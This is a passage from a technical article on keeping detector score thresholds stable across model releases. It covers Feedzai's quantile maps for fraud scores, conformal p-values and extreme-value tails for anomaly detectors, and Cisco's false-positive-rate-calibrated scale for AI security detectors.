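An error of 1691% means the top bin held about 18 times as many events as intended. A bank that set its threshold at 0.9 and expected to flag 0.1% of transactions would have flagged 1.8%. The figures for the two maps come from consecutive weeks, so a change in traffic may account for some of the difference, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole fall from 207% to 7.1%. Without any map, a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged nothing, because all the scores were below 0.1.

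The paper reports that the errors in the high bins fell significantly under the client's own map, but gives no new figure for the top bin, where a bank is most likely to put its threshold. If the bank had raised its threshold during the first 15 days until the number of alarms was manageable, most of those alarms would have disappeared when Feedzai switched to the accurate map. A threshold in MUSE keeps its effect only from the first client-specific map onwards, so a bank should either wait for that map before tuning its threshold or expect to tune it again afterwards.

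### Adding a third model

In the second test, Feedzai made the kind of update MUSE is designed for, adding a third model to a two-model ensemble that several clients shared. It examined one client's scores for three months before the update and three months after. With a map refitted to the client's recent data, the new ensemble's scores were about as close to the reference distribution as the old ensemble's had been, with larger errors only in bins with few events.

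Correia and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if they had kept the old map. The lowest bin, from 0 to 0.1, would have held about 35% too many events and every other bin too few. They conclude in the text that the bank would have had far too few alarms at any threshold above 0.1. In the caption of the accompanying figure, however, they write the opposite, that the old map would have caused "significant over-alerting" at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4.

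The numbers in the text support "too few", because if every bin above 0.1 has a shortage, fewer events than intended exceed any threshold in that range. Feedzai keeps its reference distribution secret, but the likely size of the drop can be worked out from the first test. All the unmapped scores in that test were in the lowest bin, and the reported error there is 43%, so the reference must put about 1/1.43, or 70%, of events in that bin and 30% above it. If the second client has the same reference, as is usual, the old map would have put 70% × 1.35, or about 94%, of events in the lowest bin, leaving 6% above 0.1 instead of 30%.

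The new ensemble also caught more fraud, raising recall at a 1% FPR by 1.1 percentage points. The map did not contribute to this gain, since it preserves the ranking, but it did let the bank benefit sooner. Feedzai estimates that avoiding the threshold changes brought the release forward by 10 weeks. The authors give no error range for the 1.1 points and don't make clear whether they compared the two ensembles on the same events. If the figures come from different quarters, part of the gain could be due to fraud that was easier to detect.

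Both tests are too narrow to establish that clients can ignore model updates. Each covers one client, chosen by Feedzai, which sells the system. The authors measured the distribution of scores in wide bins, not the alarms at the banks' actual thresholds, so the results can't reveal errors within the top bin. Recall at a 1% FPR applies to a bank's alarms only if its threshold produces that rate. The paper also doesn't report how many individual payments moved across a threshold. Feedzai credits MUSE with preventing more than $1.7 million of confirmed fraud at the two clients that supply labels, but that figure is for the whole product and isn't compared with results from the same models under a different map.

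### A fixed share or a fixed probability

Since the reference distribution is the same for every bank, the same share of events scores above 0.9 at each one, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same risk. Suppose two banks each flag the top 1% of payments, and fraud makes up 0.05% of payments at the first and 0.5% at the second. Even with a perfect model, at most 5% of the alarms can be correct at the first bank, compared with 50% at the second.

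Lenders face the same choice when they turn a borrower's credit score into a rating grade. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) describes two criteria for setting the limits between grades. The first keeps the probability of default in each grade constant over time, so that a grade always means the same risk. The second keeps the share of good borrowers in each grade constant, for instance 20% in the top grade, which avoids mass downgrades in a recession.

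Tasche notes that the bank has to update the limits periodically under either criterion. If the recession pushes many borrowers to worse scores but leaves the risk at each score unchanged, the limits for constant default probability barely move, but the bank has to lower those for a constant share of good borrowers. If instead more borrowers default but good and bad borrowers each score as they did before, the limits for a constant share of good borrowers can stay the same, but those for constant default probability have to change because every score now carries a higher risk.

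MUSE holds constant the share of all events that score above the threshold. This differs from Tasche's second criterion because fraud counts towards the total. The difference is small when fraud is rare but becomes important when fraud increases. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, version A raises 100 alarms and catches 30 of 50 harmful events. The table shows what happens if the number of harmful events doubles to 100, harmful and benign events each score as before, and the operator resets the threshold to keep one quantity at its old value. It assumes that TPR = FPR^0.103, a curve that passes through version A's operating point.

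| | Alarms | Harmful caught | Benign flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Share of all events fixed | 100 | 57 | 43 | 43 |
| Share of benign events fixed | 130 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Share of harmful events among alarms fixed | 217 | 65 | 152 | 35 |

When fraud increases, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the total at 100, leave it unchanged to keep the benign share fixed, or lower it to keep the risk behind an alarm fixed. With this modest rise in fraud, the fixed total catches only three fewer frauds than the fixed benign share and flags 27 fewer honest customers, which a busy review team might well prefer.

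A fixed probability suits decisions about single payments. If a shop earns $10 on a good order and loses $90 on a fraudulent one, it should block any order with a fraud probability above 10%, however many such orders arrive that day. A fixed share suits a team with a limited number of analysts. It also needs no labels, which in fraud detection arrive late or never.

Correia and colleagues give the payments companies Stripe and Kount as examples of the probability approach, and say that a score of 90 implies a 90% likelihood of fraud. Stripe's own documentation only partly supports this. *Risk setting and risk controls* defines Stripe's older score, which runs from 0 to 99, as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning. It describes the newer scores only as representing a likelihood. It never equates 90 with 90%, and neither does *How we built it*,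 the Stripe post that Correia and colleagues cite.

Stripe's published figures also fit badly with a literal reading of the scores. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says that, by default, a score of 75 or more counts as high risk and Stripe blocks the payment. The engineer's post says the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. With fraud at 1 in 1,000, a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones, and Stripe would also block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if Stripe caught every fraud, only about half of the blocked payments would be fraudulent, while a literal reading requires at least 75%. This is only a reason for doubt, because the figures are rough and the post dates from 2023, when the default may have been different.

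Worldline, another payments company, does define its score as the probability of fraud in its North American documentation, where 10 means a 10% chance and 90 means a 90% chance. A merchant would need labelled transactions to check whether the scores match this definition.

### Refitting during an attack

Correia and colleagues criticise probability scores because a wave of fraud pushes more payments over the threshold and overwhelms the analysts. They write that MUSE guarantees stable operations by holding the scores to a fixed reference. If the map is frozen, as at Sift, that guarantee holds when the model changes but not when the traffic does, so a rise in high-scoring fraud still brings the bank more alarms.

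The count returns to its target only when Feedzai refits the map, which it currently does when it deploys something new. It plans to add automatic refits whenever monitoring detects that the distribution has drifted. A wave of fraud could then trigger a refit that raises the threshold. In that case MUSE would behave much like the rolling percentile that Sift warned about, unless the monitoring could distinguish an attack from a harmless change in traffic, which is difficult without labels.

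The problem can arise even without automatic refits. In the paper's example, Feedzai adds a third model to an ensemble to deal with a new fraud pattern. A provider does that when the new fraud is already under way, so the recent data it uses to fit the new map may contain a lot of that fraud.

Suppose harmful events rise from 50 to 200 in 10,000. To isolate the effect of the map, assume the model does not improve and stays on the curve in the table. Under the old map, the bank gets 189 alarms and catches 120 of the 200 harmful events. After a refit on the attack traffic, it gets 100 alarms again and catches about 94, so it misses 26 more. Nearly all of the remaining alarms are correct, so analysts may think the monitor has improved. The refitted map continues to do harm after the attack, as does a Sift map built while fraud was high. When harmful events fall back to 50, the bank gets only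 about 30 alarms and catches 23.

Feedzai could avoid much of this by running the new ensemble on stored events from before the attack and fitting the map to those scores. The bank would then see extra alarms for as long as the attack lasted. Whether it wants them depends on how many more its analysts can review. Feedzai would have to ask the bank, because neither the scores nor the reference distribution contains that information. The paper doesn't test either choice during a rise in fraud.

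Stripe lets the share vary instead of fixing it. Its optional "dynamic risk thresholds" block additional payments of elevated or high risk while an account is under fraud pressure, then return to the default. This is easier for Stripe than it would be for Feedzai, because Stripe blocks the payments itself and doesn't have to limit alerts to what a bank's reviewers can handle.

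## Anomaly detectors: scores as ranks against normal behaviour

Sift and Feedzai train their models on labelled fraud, whereas an anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. It learns what normal events look like and scores each new event by how badly it fits. Its reference set also usually contains only normal events, so a rank within that set controls the false positive rate (FPR) rather than the alert rate, which Feedzai's ranks control. Treating "normal" as "benign" is a simplification, because honest customers sometimes behave oddly and careful attackers behave normally.

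### Scores without a common unit

Some detectors score an event by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Others estimate how densely normal events cluster around it, or compress and rebuild the event, using the reconstruction error as the score. None of these scores has a natural unit. Distances grow a hundredfold if an engineer switches from metres to centimetres. Reconstruction errors shrink when a new version rebuilds all events more accurately, so an unchanged threshold raises fewer alarms.

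*Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) shows that anomaly detectors score events on very different scales. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around an event with the density around its neighbours, is about 1 for normal events. A related distance-based score is about 0.5 for them. An angle-based detector called ABOD gave values from 0 to over 80,000 on one small artificial data set, and its low values are the suspicious ones. Even with a single method, a score that marks an outlier in one data set can be ordinary in another.

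They propose two steps. Regularisation brings normal events to about 0 and leaves outliers well above it. For LOF, this means subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with 0. For ABOD, it means taking −log(S/S_max), which also turns the scale around. Normalisation then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The simplest way is min-max scaling, (S − min)/(max − min). Kriegel and colleagues had better results with Gaussian scaling, which starts from the z-score, z = (S − mean)/standard deviation, and computes

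max(0, 2Φ(z) − 1)

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Every score below the mean becomes 0, a loss they accept because the order of the normal events hardly matters.

To see how these scales differ from ranks, suppose ten normal events have skewed distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 14 and 50. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 13.8.

| Distance | Min-max | z-score | Gaussian scaling | Rank (share at or below) |
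|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.90 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

If the largest distance had been 500 instead of 50, the min-max score of the event at distance 14 would have dropped from 0.27 to 0.03 and its z-score from 0.29 to −0.28, but its rank would still be 0.9. A min-max threshold of 0.2 would then flag one of the ten events instead of two, so a single reference event can change which events the threshold flags.

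The z-score also fails to account for the shape of the distribution, since it fixes only the mean and the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal curve, 0.13% of events lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8% for an exponential curve. A detector whose scores change from normal to exponential after retraining could therefore raise about 14 times as many alarms at the same z-score threshold.

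Kriegel and colleagues tested whether their rescaled scores work as rough probabilities of being an outlier. Their error measure averages the probability wrongly given to normal events and the probability wrongly withheld from outliers. On artificial data, a nearest-neighbour distance had an error of 20.4% after min-max scaling, 3.3% after Gaussian scaling and 25.0% as a rank. The figure for ranks comes almost entirely from how the error is measured. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, so normal events average about 0.5 however good the detector is, and this alone adds about 25% to the error. The result shows that ranks are poor probabilities, but it doesn't count against using them as a stable scale for thresholds.

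When they averaged four detectors on a network-intrusion data set, their rescaling raised AUROC from 0.910 to 0.941. Standardising by mean and standard deviation reached 0.939, and did slightly better than their method on a collection of images. They also caution that putting scores on a common range doesn't give them a common meaning, since each value is a probability only under its own detector's assumptions.

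### The conformal p-value

A rank does have a meaning that carries over from one detector to another. Take n normal reference events that played no part in training the detector, and let s be the score of a new event. Its conformal p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of reference scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

A smaller p-value is more suspicious, so 1 − p follows the usual convention that higher scores mean more suspicion. The operator picks a level α, such as 1%, and raises an alarm when p ≤ α.

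This rule limits false alarms if the n reference scores and the score of a new normal event are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Let R be the new score's position counted from the top, so that p = R/(n + 1). Without ties, R is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. An alarm requires R ≤ α(n + 1), and therefore

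P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate, because the formula counts a tied reference score against the new event's claim to be unusual. The added 1 matters too: without it, an event above every reference score would get a p-value of zero and raise an alarm at any level, though this happens to a normal event once in n + 1 times. The proof never uses the way the detector computes its scores. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) accordingly presents the method as a wrapper for any detector.

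In principle, the operator can handle an update by rescoring the reference events with the new version and keeping α. The bound then holds again, however much the raw scores changed. It doesn't hold if the operator compares new scores with the old version's stored ones. It also fails if engineers train the new version on the reference events, because detectors tend to give those events lower scores than fresh ones, which leads to too many false alarms. Undetected attacks in the reference set have the opposite effect, making real attacks easier to miss. If ten of them have the highest scores among 999 reference events, a new event has to outscore at least one of them to raise an alarm at the 1% level.

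A change in traffic can also break exchangeability. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) examines detectors with very few reference scores. With four, the p-value can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and at most 20% of normal images should get 0.2. But 34.1% got 0.2 when noise was added to test images from a standard inspection data set and the reference images were left clean. To fix this, the operator would need reference images with the same noise, because rescoring the clean ones would not help.

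### What the guarantee averages over

Even when exchangeability holds, α bounds only the average FPR over random draws of the reference set and the new event. But an operator usually uses one reference set for months. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with continuous scores, the FPR for a given reference set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. Feedzai's sample-size rule is based on the same kind of distribution.

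With 999 reference events and α = 1%, the FPR averages exactly 1% over all possible reference sets. It lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of them, and is above 1% in about 46%. Adding reference events narrows this range slowly. Bates and colleagues note that an FPR above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 events, and by their formula the chance is about 3%. They also construct more cautious p-values, whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%.

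All new events are compared with the same reference set, so a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts all their p-values together. This matters if an operator combines a day's p-values to test whether the traffic as a whole has become abnormal. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine them, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new events as reference events, a version of Fisher's test meant to give a false warning 5% of the time does so about 20.5% of the time.

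The average can also hide differences between groups of events, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes. A shop with an overall FPR of 1% might have 0.5% for old customers and 5% for new ones. One remedy is to rank each event only against reference events from its own group. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) does this by comparing each particle shower with reference showers of similar energy, which bounds the FPR separately in every energy range. Each group then needs a reference set large enough for the level the operator wants.

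### The smallest possible p-value

With n reference events, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). For 999 reference events the minimum is 0.001, so an operator who sets α to 0.0005 will never see an alarm, however extreme the event. On a dashboard, this looks like a perfect FPR. Values of α between multiples of 0.001 are in effect rounded down, so 0.0015 has the same effect as 0.001. An FPR of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 reference events.

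A reference set of the minimum size is also unreliable. At α = 0.001 with 999 reference events, the alarm threshold is the highest reference score, so the FPR depends on how extreme that one event is. In 95% of reference sets, the FPR lies between 0.0025% and 0.37%, an almost 150-fold range.

The limit becomes tighter when an operator wants to control precision. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values work with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below a target q. The procedure sorts m events by p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags those k events. The effective threshold loosens when many events look suspicious, much as the operator in the earlier fraud example had to lower the threshold to keep precision constant.

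Suppose 50 of 10,000 events are harmful, all 50 outscore every reference event, and the target is for 10% of alarms to be false. With 999 reference events, the minimum p-value is 0.001, so the procedure must flag at least 100 events or none. Only the 50 harmful events and about ten benign ones outscore the whole reference set, which isn't enough. With 1,999 reference events, the minimum p-value falls to 0.0005 and the procedure flags all 50 harmful events.

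Operators can make the problem worse when they correct for a change in traffic, commonly by giving more weight to reference events that resemble current traffic. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that the smallest possible p-value then equals the new event's share of the total weight. If that share is 1%, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, even with thousands of reference events. Randomising the p-value allows smaller values, but identical events can then get different p-values, and the randomness grows with the new event's share.

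### What ranks discard

In the data set of ten distances, a new event at 51 and another at 500 both get a p-value of 1/11. With 999 reference events, an event that scores barely above the highest of them and one that scores ten times higher both get 0.001. The tie makes no difference at a single threshold, because either both events raise an alarm or neither does, but it matters to an analyst who has to decide which of 100 alarms to read first.

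When a system combines ranks, a cap on each rank can understate an extreme score. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) detects images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. It computes two scores for each image, turns each into a rank among benign images, converts the ranks to values on a normal curve, and adds the squares. To avoid infinite values, it caps the rank at 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of reference images. With 1,000 reference images, no single score can contribute more than 3.29², or 10.8. An image with one score far beyond anything in the reference set and the other at the median therefore gets a total of no more than 10.8, the same as an image at the 99th percentile on both scores (2 × 2.33²).

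Converting raw scores to ranks discards the ratios between them, which are informative only if the detector's scale relates in some regular way to how rare an event is. If an engineer replaces each score with its base-10 logarithm, an event that scored ten times higher than another now scores one unit higher, although neither the events nor their ranks have changed. An operator can keep the raw scores to break ties among the top ranks within one version, but not across versions, because raw scores from different versions have no common unit.

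### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to assign probabilities beyond the highest reference score. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, observe that most outlier detectors need either hand-set thresholds or assumptions about the distribution of the data. Their alternative adapts a method called peaks over threshold. It picks a starting point τ high in the distribution, takes the N scores above τ out of n, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The estimated chance that a normal event scores at least s is then

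(N/n) × (1 + ξ(s − τ)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. At ξ = 0 the tail falls off exponentially, and a larger ξ makes very high scores more likely. Solving for s gives the threshold for any desired FPR, including one far below 1/n.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference scores lie above τ = 10 and the fit gives β = 2. The table shows how much the result depends on ξ.

| ξ | Chance that a normal event scores 25 or more | Threshold for an FPR of 0.01% |
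|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 90,000 | 20.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 4,900 | 28.9 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 1,600 | 46.6 |

Twenty scores are too few to determine which row is right. If the true ξ is 0.2, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.27, so all three rows are compatible with the same data. The method does separate an event at 25 from one at 250. At ξ = 0.2, it gives the event at 250 odds of about 1 in 500 million, though that number shouldn't be taken literally.

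Fitting the tail also assumes that it keeps the fitted shape beyond the last observation, which is mathematically justified only as τ approaches the upper end of the distribution. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a high τ leaves too few scores for a stable fit and a low τ includes scores that don't belong to the tail. Conformal ranks don't make this assumption, so they can't go below 1/(n + 1). The method in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) ties released scores to fixed FPRs. It also extrapolates past the reference data, but Berlin states that the extrapolated points are not new statistical evidence.

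Siffer and colleagues designed their method for streaming data, with one variant for data that drift. A threshold that updates with the stream does not need refitting by hand, but it has the same weakness as Sift's rolling percentile, because harmful events that increase slowly enough can become part of the normal tail.

### Ranking each retrained model against its own scores

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, tested ranks on models that had actually been retrained. The models forecast whether a statistical test will start to flag a stock within the next 5, 10 or 20 trading days. The test flags periods in which a share price accelerates too fast for a random walk. The data cover 350 US stocks from 2004 to 2011, and a new flag follows within 5 trading days for about 0.4% of the daily observations.

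Singh used five consecutive test periods of 126 trading days each. For every period, a fresh model learned from all the earlier history up to a cut-off. After a gap of 140 trading days came a validation block of 126 days, then another gap, then the test period. The gaps prevent the same prices from entering both training and testing. Singh then replaced each test score q by its percentile among the scores that the same model had given in its validation block:

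u(q) = share of validation scores at or below q

That block contains events with an onset ahead as well as events without one, so a threshold on u is meant to keep the alert rate stable rather than the false positive rate (FPR).

Pooling all five test periods into one list shows whether scores from different models are comparable. The table gives AUROC and average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and equals the prevalence if the scores carry no information.

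| Horizon | Prevalence | Average precision, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.0036 | 0.0049 → 0.0195 | 0.541 → 0.878 |
| 10 days | 0.0068 | 0.0075 → 0.0264 | 0.561 → 0.749 |
| 20 days | 0.0132 | 0.0125 → 0.0326 | 0.491 → 0.671 |

Singh had already converted the "before" scores into probabilities with Platt scaling on each validation block, but the pooled list was still little better than chance.

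The gain comes from putting the models' scores on a common scale, not from better forecasts. Suppose one model gives 0.30 to an event that precedes an onset and 0.10 and 0.20 to two that don't, while the next model gives 0.03 to an event that precedes an onset and 0.01 and 0.02 to two that don't. Each model ranks its own events perfectly, but when the scores are pooled, 0.03 falls below 0.10 and 0.20, and AUROC drops to 0.75. If percentiles put each model's top event at 0.99 and the others at 0.5 and 0.8, AUROC returns to 1.

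Within a period, u never reverses the order of two scores, just like the quantile map, and can only create ties, when two test scores fall between the same two neighbouring validation scores. Singh concludes that the pooled improvement measures only how far the models' scales had drifted apart. Strictly, this holds only if there are no ties, but ties are very likely with about 43,000 test scores per period and at most 44,100 validation scores (126 days times 350 stocks). Most ties would barely affect the metrics, but all test scores above the validation maximum become equal, and average precision is most sensitive at the top of the list.

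Comparable scores didn't guarantee a stable number of alarms. Singh also set thresholds on the validation blocks to allow 0.5 false alerts per stock per year, but at the 10-day horizon the model trained on the full data produced 1.16 in the test periods. Percentile thresholds would not have helped, because the distribution of scores had changed between validation and test. Singh gives a corrected percentile with a conformal guarantee, but it counts validation scores at or below the new one, so it bounds how often unusually low scores occur. For an alarm on high scores, it would have to count validation scores at or above the new one.

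In the second half of 2010, the 10-day forecasts had an AUROC of 0.137, far worse than guessing. Converting the scores to percentiles did not correct this because it preserved their order. The relation between inputs and outcomes had reversed for four measures of volatility and skewness. A check for shifts in the inputs would have missed the problem, since the inputs had shifted less than in another period with no such reversal. Singh suggests checking for reversals on each validation block and withholding the scores if one appears. This check requires labels, and Singh devised it after seeing the period that failed, so it still needs a test on new data.

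## Cisco: a score defined by its false-positive rate

Detectors trained on examples of attacks can also score events by how they rank against benign events. Berlin, who works on attack detectors for AI systems at Cisco, proposed a scale of this kind in July 2026. For each release, engineers score a set of benign events with the new detector and fit a transform that maps its scores onto a fixed scale. On that scale, 1% of benign events score 0.30 or more, 0.1% score 0.50 or more and 0.01% score 0.70 or more.

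Cisco's *Consistent Security Model Deployment with FPR Calibration* gives the example of a customer who blocks requests at 0.50, raises an alert at 0.30 and only adds information to the logs at 0.10. Customers choose different thresholds, so Cisco wants the whole scale to keep its meaning. Like Feedzai, Cisco fixes the target in advance, so engineers don't need scores from the old release, and an error in one release's transform doesn't carry over to the next.

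### Why only benign events

Cisco retrains its detectors often because attackers change their methods when a detector improves. A training set contains only past attacks, so a scale that depended on them would shift with each new wave of attacks. Berlin considers legitimate traffic much steadier. It is also plentiful, and it shows directly how much legitimate activity a threshold will interrupt.

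Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks at any threshold near the top of its range. Cisco calibrates one release in a quiet month, with 100 attacks per million requests, and the next in a month with 1,000. If Cisco built its scale on all traffic, as Sift and Feedzai do, a threshold set for a 0.1% alert rate would raise 1,000 alarms per million requests in both months. In the quiet month, 80 of those would be attacks and 920 benign, an FPR of 0.092%. In the busy month, 800 would be attacks and 200 benign, an FPR of 0.020%. The later release would keep its much stricter threshold after the attacks ended. A scale built on benign events would give both releases an FPR of 0.1%.

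The total number of alarms then varies, from 1,080 per million in the quiet month to about 1,800 in the busy one. Cisco describes a blocking tier as flagging about 1 in 1,000 requests, and suggests that a product team can reason about alert volume without knowing how common attacks will be, but this is true only of false alarms. Cisco says attacks are usually below 0.1% of traffic, but the example shows that even that share can nearly double the total.

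### From raw scores to the fixed scale

Berlin's software sorts the scores that the new release gives to n benign events. It labels the k-th highest score with an estimate of the FPR of a threshold placed there. The simplest estimate is k/n. Joining the labelled points with straight lines produces a curve that gives the raw threshold for any FPR.

The software then looks up the raw threshold for each FPR in a long list and replaces the FPR with its value on the fixed scale. The resulting pairs form a curve from raw to calibrated scores, which Cisco ships with the detector. Like a rank score, the curve never reverses the order of two events. With 10,000 points it takes up less than 200 KB, whether the benign set contains 1,000 events or 10 million.

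Between the anchors, the scale is linear in the logarithm of the FPR. From 1% down to 0.01%, this gives

calibrated score = −0.1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(FPR)

with the FPR written as a fraction. If 0.3% of benign events reach some raw score, log₁₀(0.003) is −2.52 and the calibrated score is about 0.40. Each tenfold drop in FPR adds 0.20, and raising a threshold by 0.01 removes about 11% of the false alarms anywhere in this range. An ordinary rank score would squeeze the same range between 0.99 and 0.9999.

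The table shows two imaginary releases with very different raw scores.

| Benign events at or above the score | Calibrated score | Raw score, old release | Raw score, new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 0.3% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

A customer who blocks at 0.50 is effectively using a raw threshold of 0.88 with the old release and 0.55 with the new one. If the customer had kept the raw threshold of 0.88, the new release would have blocked fewer than 1 in 10,000 benign requests, and probably far fewer attacks than it could have.

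Berlin set a score of 0.50 to correspond to an FPR of 0.1% because one false alarm per 1,000 benign events is a practical planning point for automatic action in AI security. Companies in other fields can move the anchors, but they must do so before customers set their thresholds, because moving them later would change what those thresholds mean.

The scale also makes different detectors easier to compare. A score of 0.50 is equally rare among benign events for a detector of data leaks and a detector of prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. As Cisco points out, the FPR of the two combined has to be measured separately, because it depends on how often both react to the same benign request. It can be from 0.1% to 0.2% if a customer blocks a request when either detector reaches 0.50, and from zero to 0.1% if both must reach 0.50.

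### The right label for a rank

The label k/n is the share of calibration events that score at or above the threshold, but customers care about the false-positive rate on new events. A new benign event is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, as with conformal p-values, so the false-positive rate at the k-th highest score averages k/(n + 1) over many calibration sets.

An average can still mislead because most calibration sets give an FPR below it and a few give one far above it. Berlin therefore uses a formula by Filliben that approximates the median, so that the real FPR is about as likely to be above the label as below it. The label is (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), except at the two ends of the ranking. For the highest score it is 1 − 0.5^(1/n). Snyder, in *The Maximum Relative Error in the Filliben Approximation*, puts the approximation's largest error at only about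 1.6% of the average distance between neighbouring medians.

With 1,000 benign events, the labels are as follows.

| Position from the top | k/n | k/(n + 1) | Filliben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000% | 0.0999% | 0.0693% |
| 2 | 0.2000% | 0.1998% | 0.1682% |
| 10 | 1.000% | 0.999% | 0.968% |
| 100 | 10.00% | 9.99% | 9.96% |

The choice between the median and k/(n + 1) matters only for the few highest scores, and the median isn't always better there. At the top score, the average FPR is 44% higher than the Filliben label, so a company that runs many detectors and has to deal with every false alarm would do better with k/(n + 1). *FPRCal*, the PyPI download page for Berlin's software, lists this formula as an option.

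A small benign set leaves the real FPR uncertain, however the scores are labelled. *FARE* (2026), a paper on catching providers who secretly swap one image generator for another, quantifies this uncertainty. With 10,000 benign scores and a target FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the paper gives a 95% range of 0.048% to 0.171% for the real FPR. Filliben's correction changes that score's label by only about 3%.

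Because of this uncertainty, customers can see the false-positive rate (FPR) jump between releases. If engineers calibrate two releases on separate sets of 10,000 benign events, the FPR at 0.50 might easily be 0.08% for one and 0.12% for the other, which is 50% more false alarms. Using the same events for both would reduce the jump, because the errors partly cancel if the two detectors rank those events similarly. But the events would then be older with each release.

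### The test on card payments

Berlin tested the method on a public data set from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. He fitted the transform on 59,706 benign payments and measured the FPR on another 139,315. The remaining 85,294 benign payments presumably went into training the detector.

For target FPRs from 10% to 0.1%, the measured rate differed from the target by at most 2.3% in relative terms. At 0.01%, the difference was 7.2%. About 14 held-out payments should have reached that threshold and 13 did, so one more would have brought the error below 1%. The 95% interval for the real FPR is 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so it could plausibly be as low as half the target or as high as 60% above it.

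The results are better than one should expect from this method. At a target FPR of 0.01%, the threshold depends on roughly the six highest of the 59,706 fitting scores. In 95% of such fits, the real FPR would lie between about 0.004% and 0.020%. By Cisco's rule of thumb, a looser version of Feedzai's, getting within 50% of this target takes 160,000 benign events. Even at 0.1%, where about 60 fitting payments and 139 held-out ones should exceed the threshold, chance alone typically produces an error of around 15%. Another random split of the same payments would probably give worse results, even though the method would be working just as well.

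These results come from one detector on one split, not from successive releases. According to PyPI, the software's demonstration trains two detectors, but both use the same card data, so neither is a successor retrained on later payments. This matters little for the calculation itself, because the method calibrates each release from scratch. A test on one detector is therefore reasonable evidence that the same calculation will work for the next, but not that customers would have had a steady FPR through a year of releases, while their traffic changed and the benign set aged. No split of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data could show that, because all the payments took place within two days in September 2013.

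### Attacks in the benign set

Engineers who collect benign events from live traffic will also collect some attacks. If nobody removes them, the score is calibrated on all traffic, and in the busy month of the earlier example the FPR at 0.50 would be 0.020% instead of 0.1%. If engineers removed 900 of the 1,000 attacks per million requests, the FPR would be about 0.092%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that hidden outliers lower the FPR in this way as long as they tend to score higher than normal events. They also measured the effect on six image data sets at a target FPR of 1%, comparing two ways of cleaning the reference set. One discards as many of the highest scores as there are outliers, without checking them. The other has a person label the 50 highest-scoring images and removes only the real outliers.

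| Outliers in the reference set | FPR, all left in | FPR, highest scores discarded | FPR, top 50 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

A detector using a perfectly clean set would have caught 55% more outliers than one using a set with 3% outliers, and labelling 50 images achieved nearly all of that gain. Discarding the highest scores catches even more outliers, but only because it also removes unusual normal images, so it raises far more false alarms than the operator agreed to.

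The low FPRs on Cisco's scale require very clean data. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, a paper on Cisco's guardrails that Berlin co-wrote, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) consider a labelling error rate above the target FPR unworkable. At a score of 0.70, that allows at most one mistake in 10,000 events. They label events by combining the judgements of several language models and human reviewers with hand-written patterns for known attacks and the original labels of public data sets.

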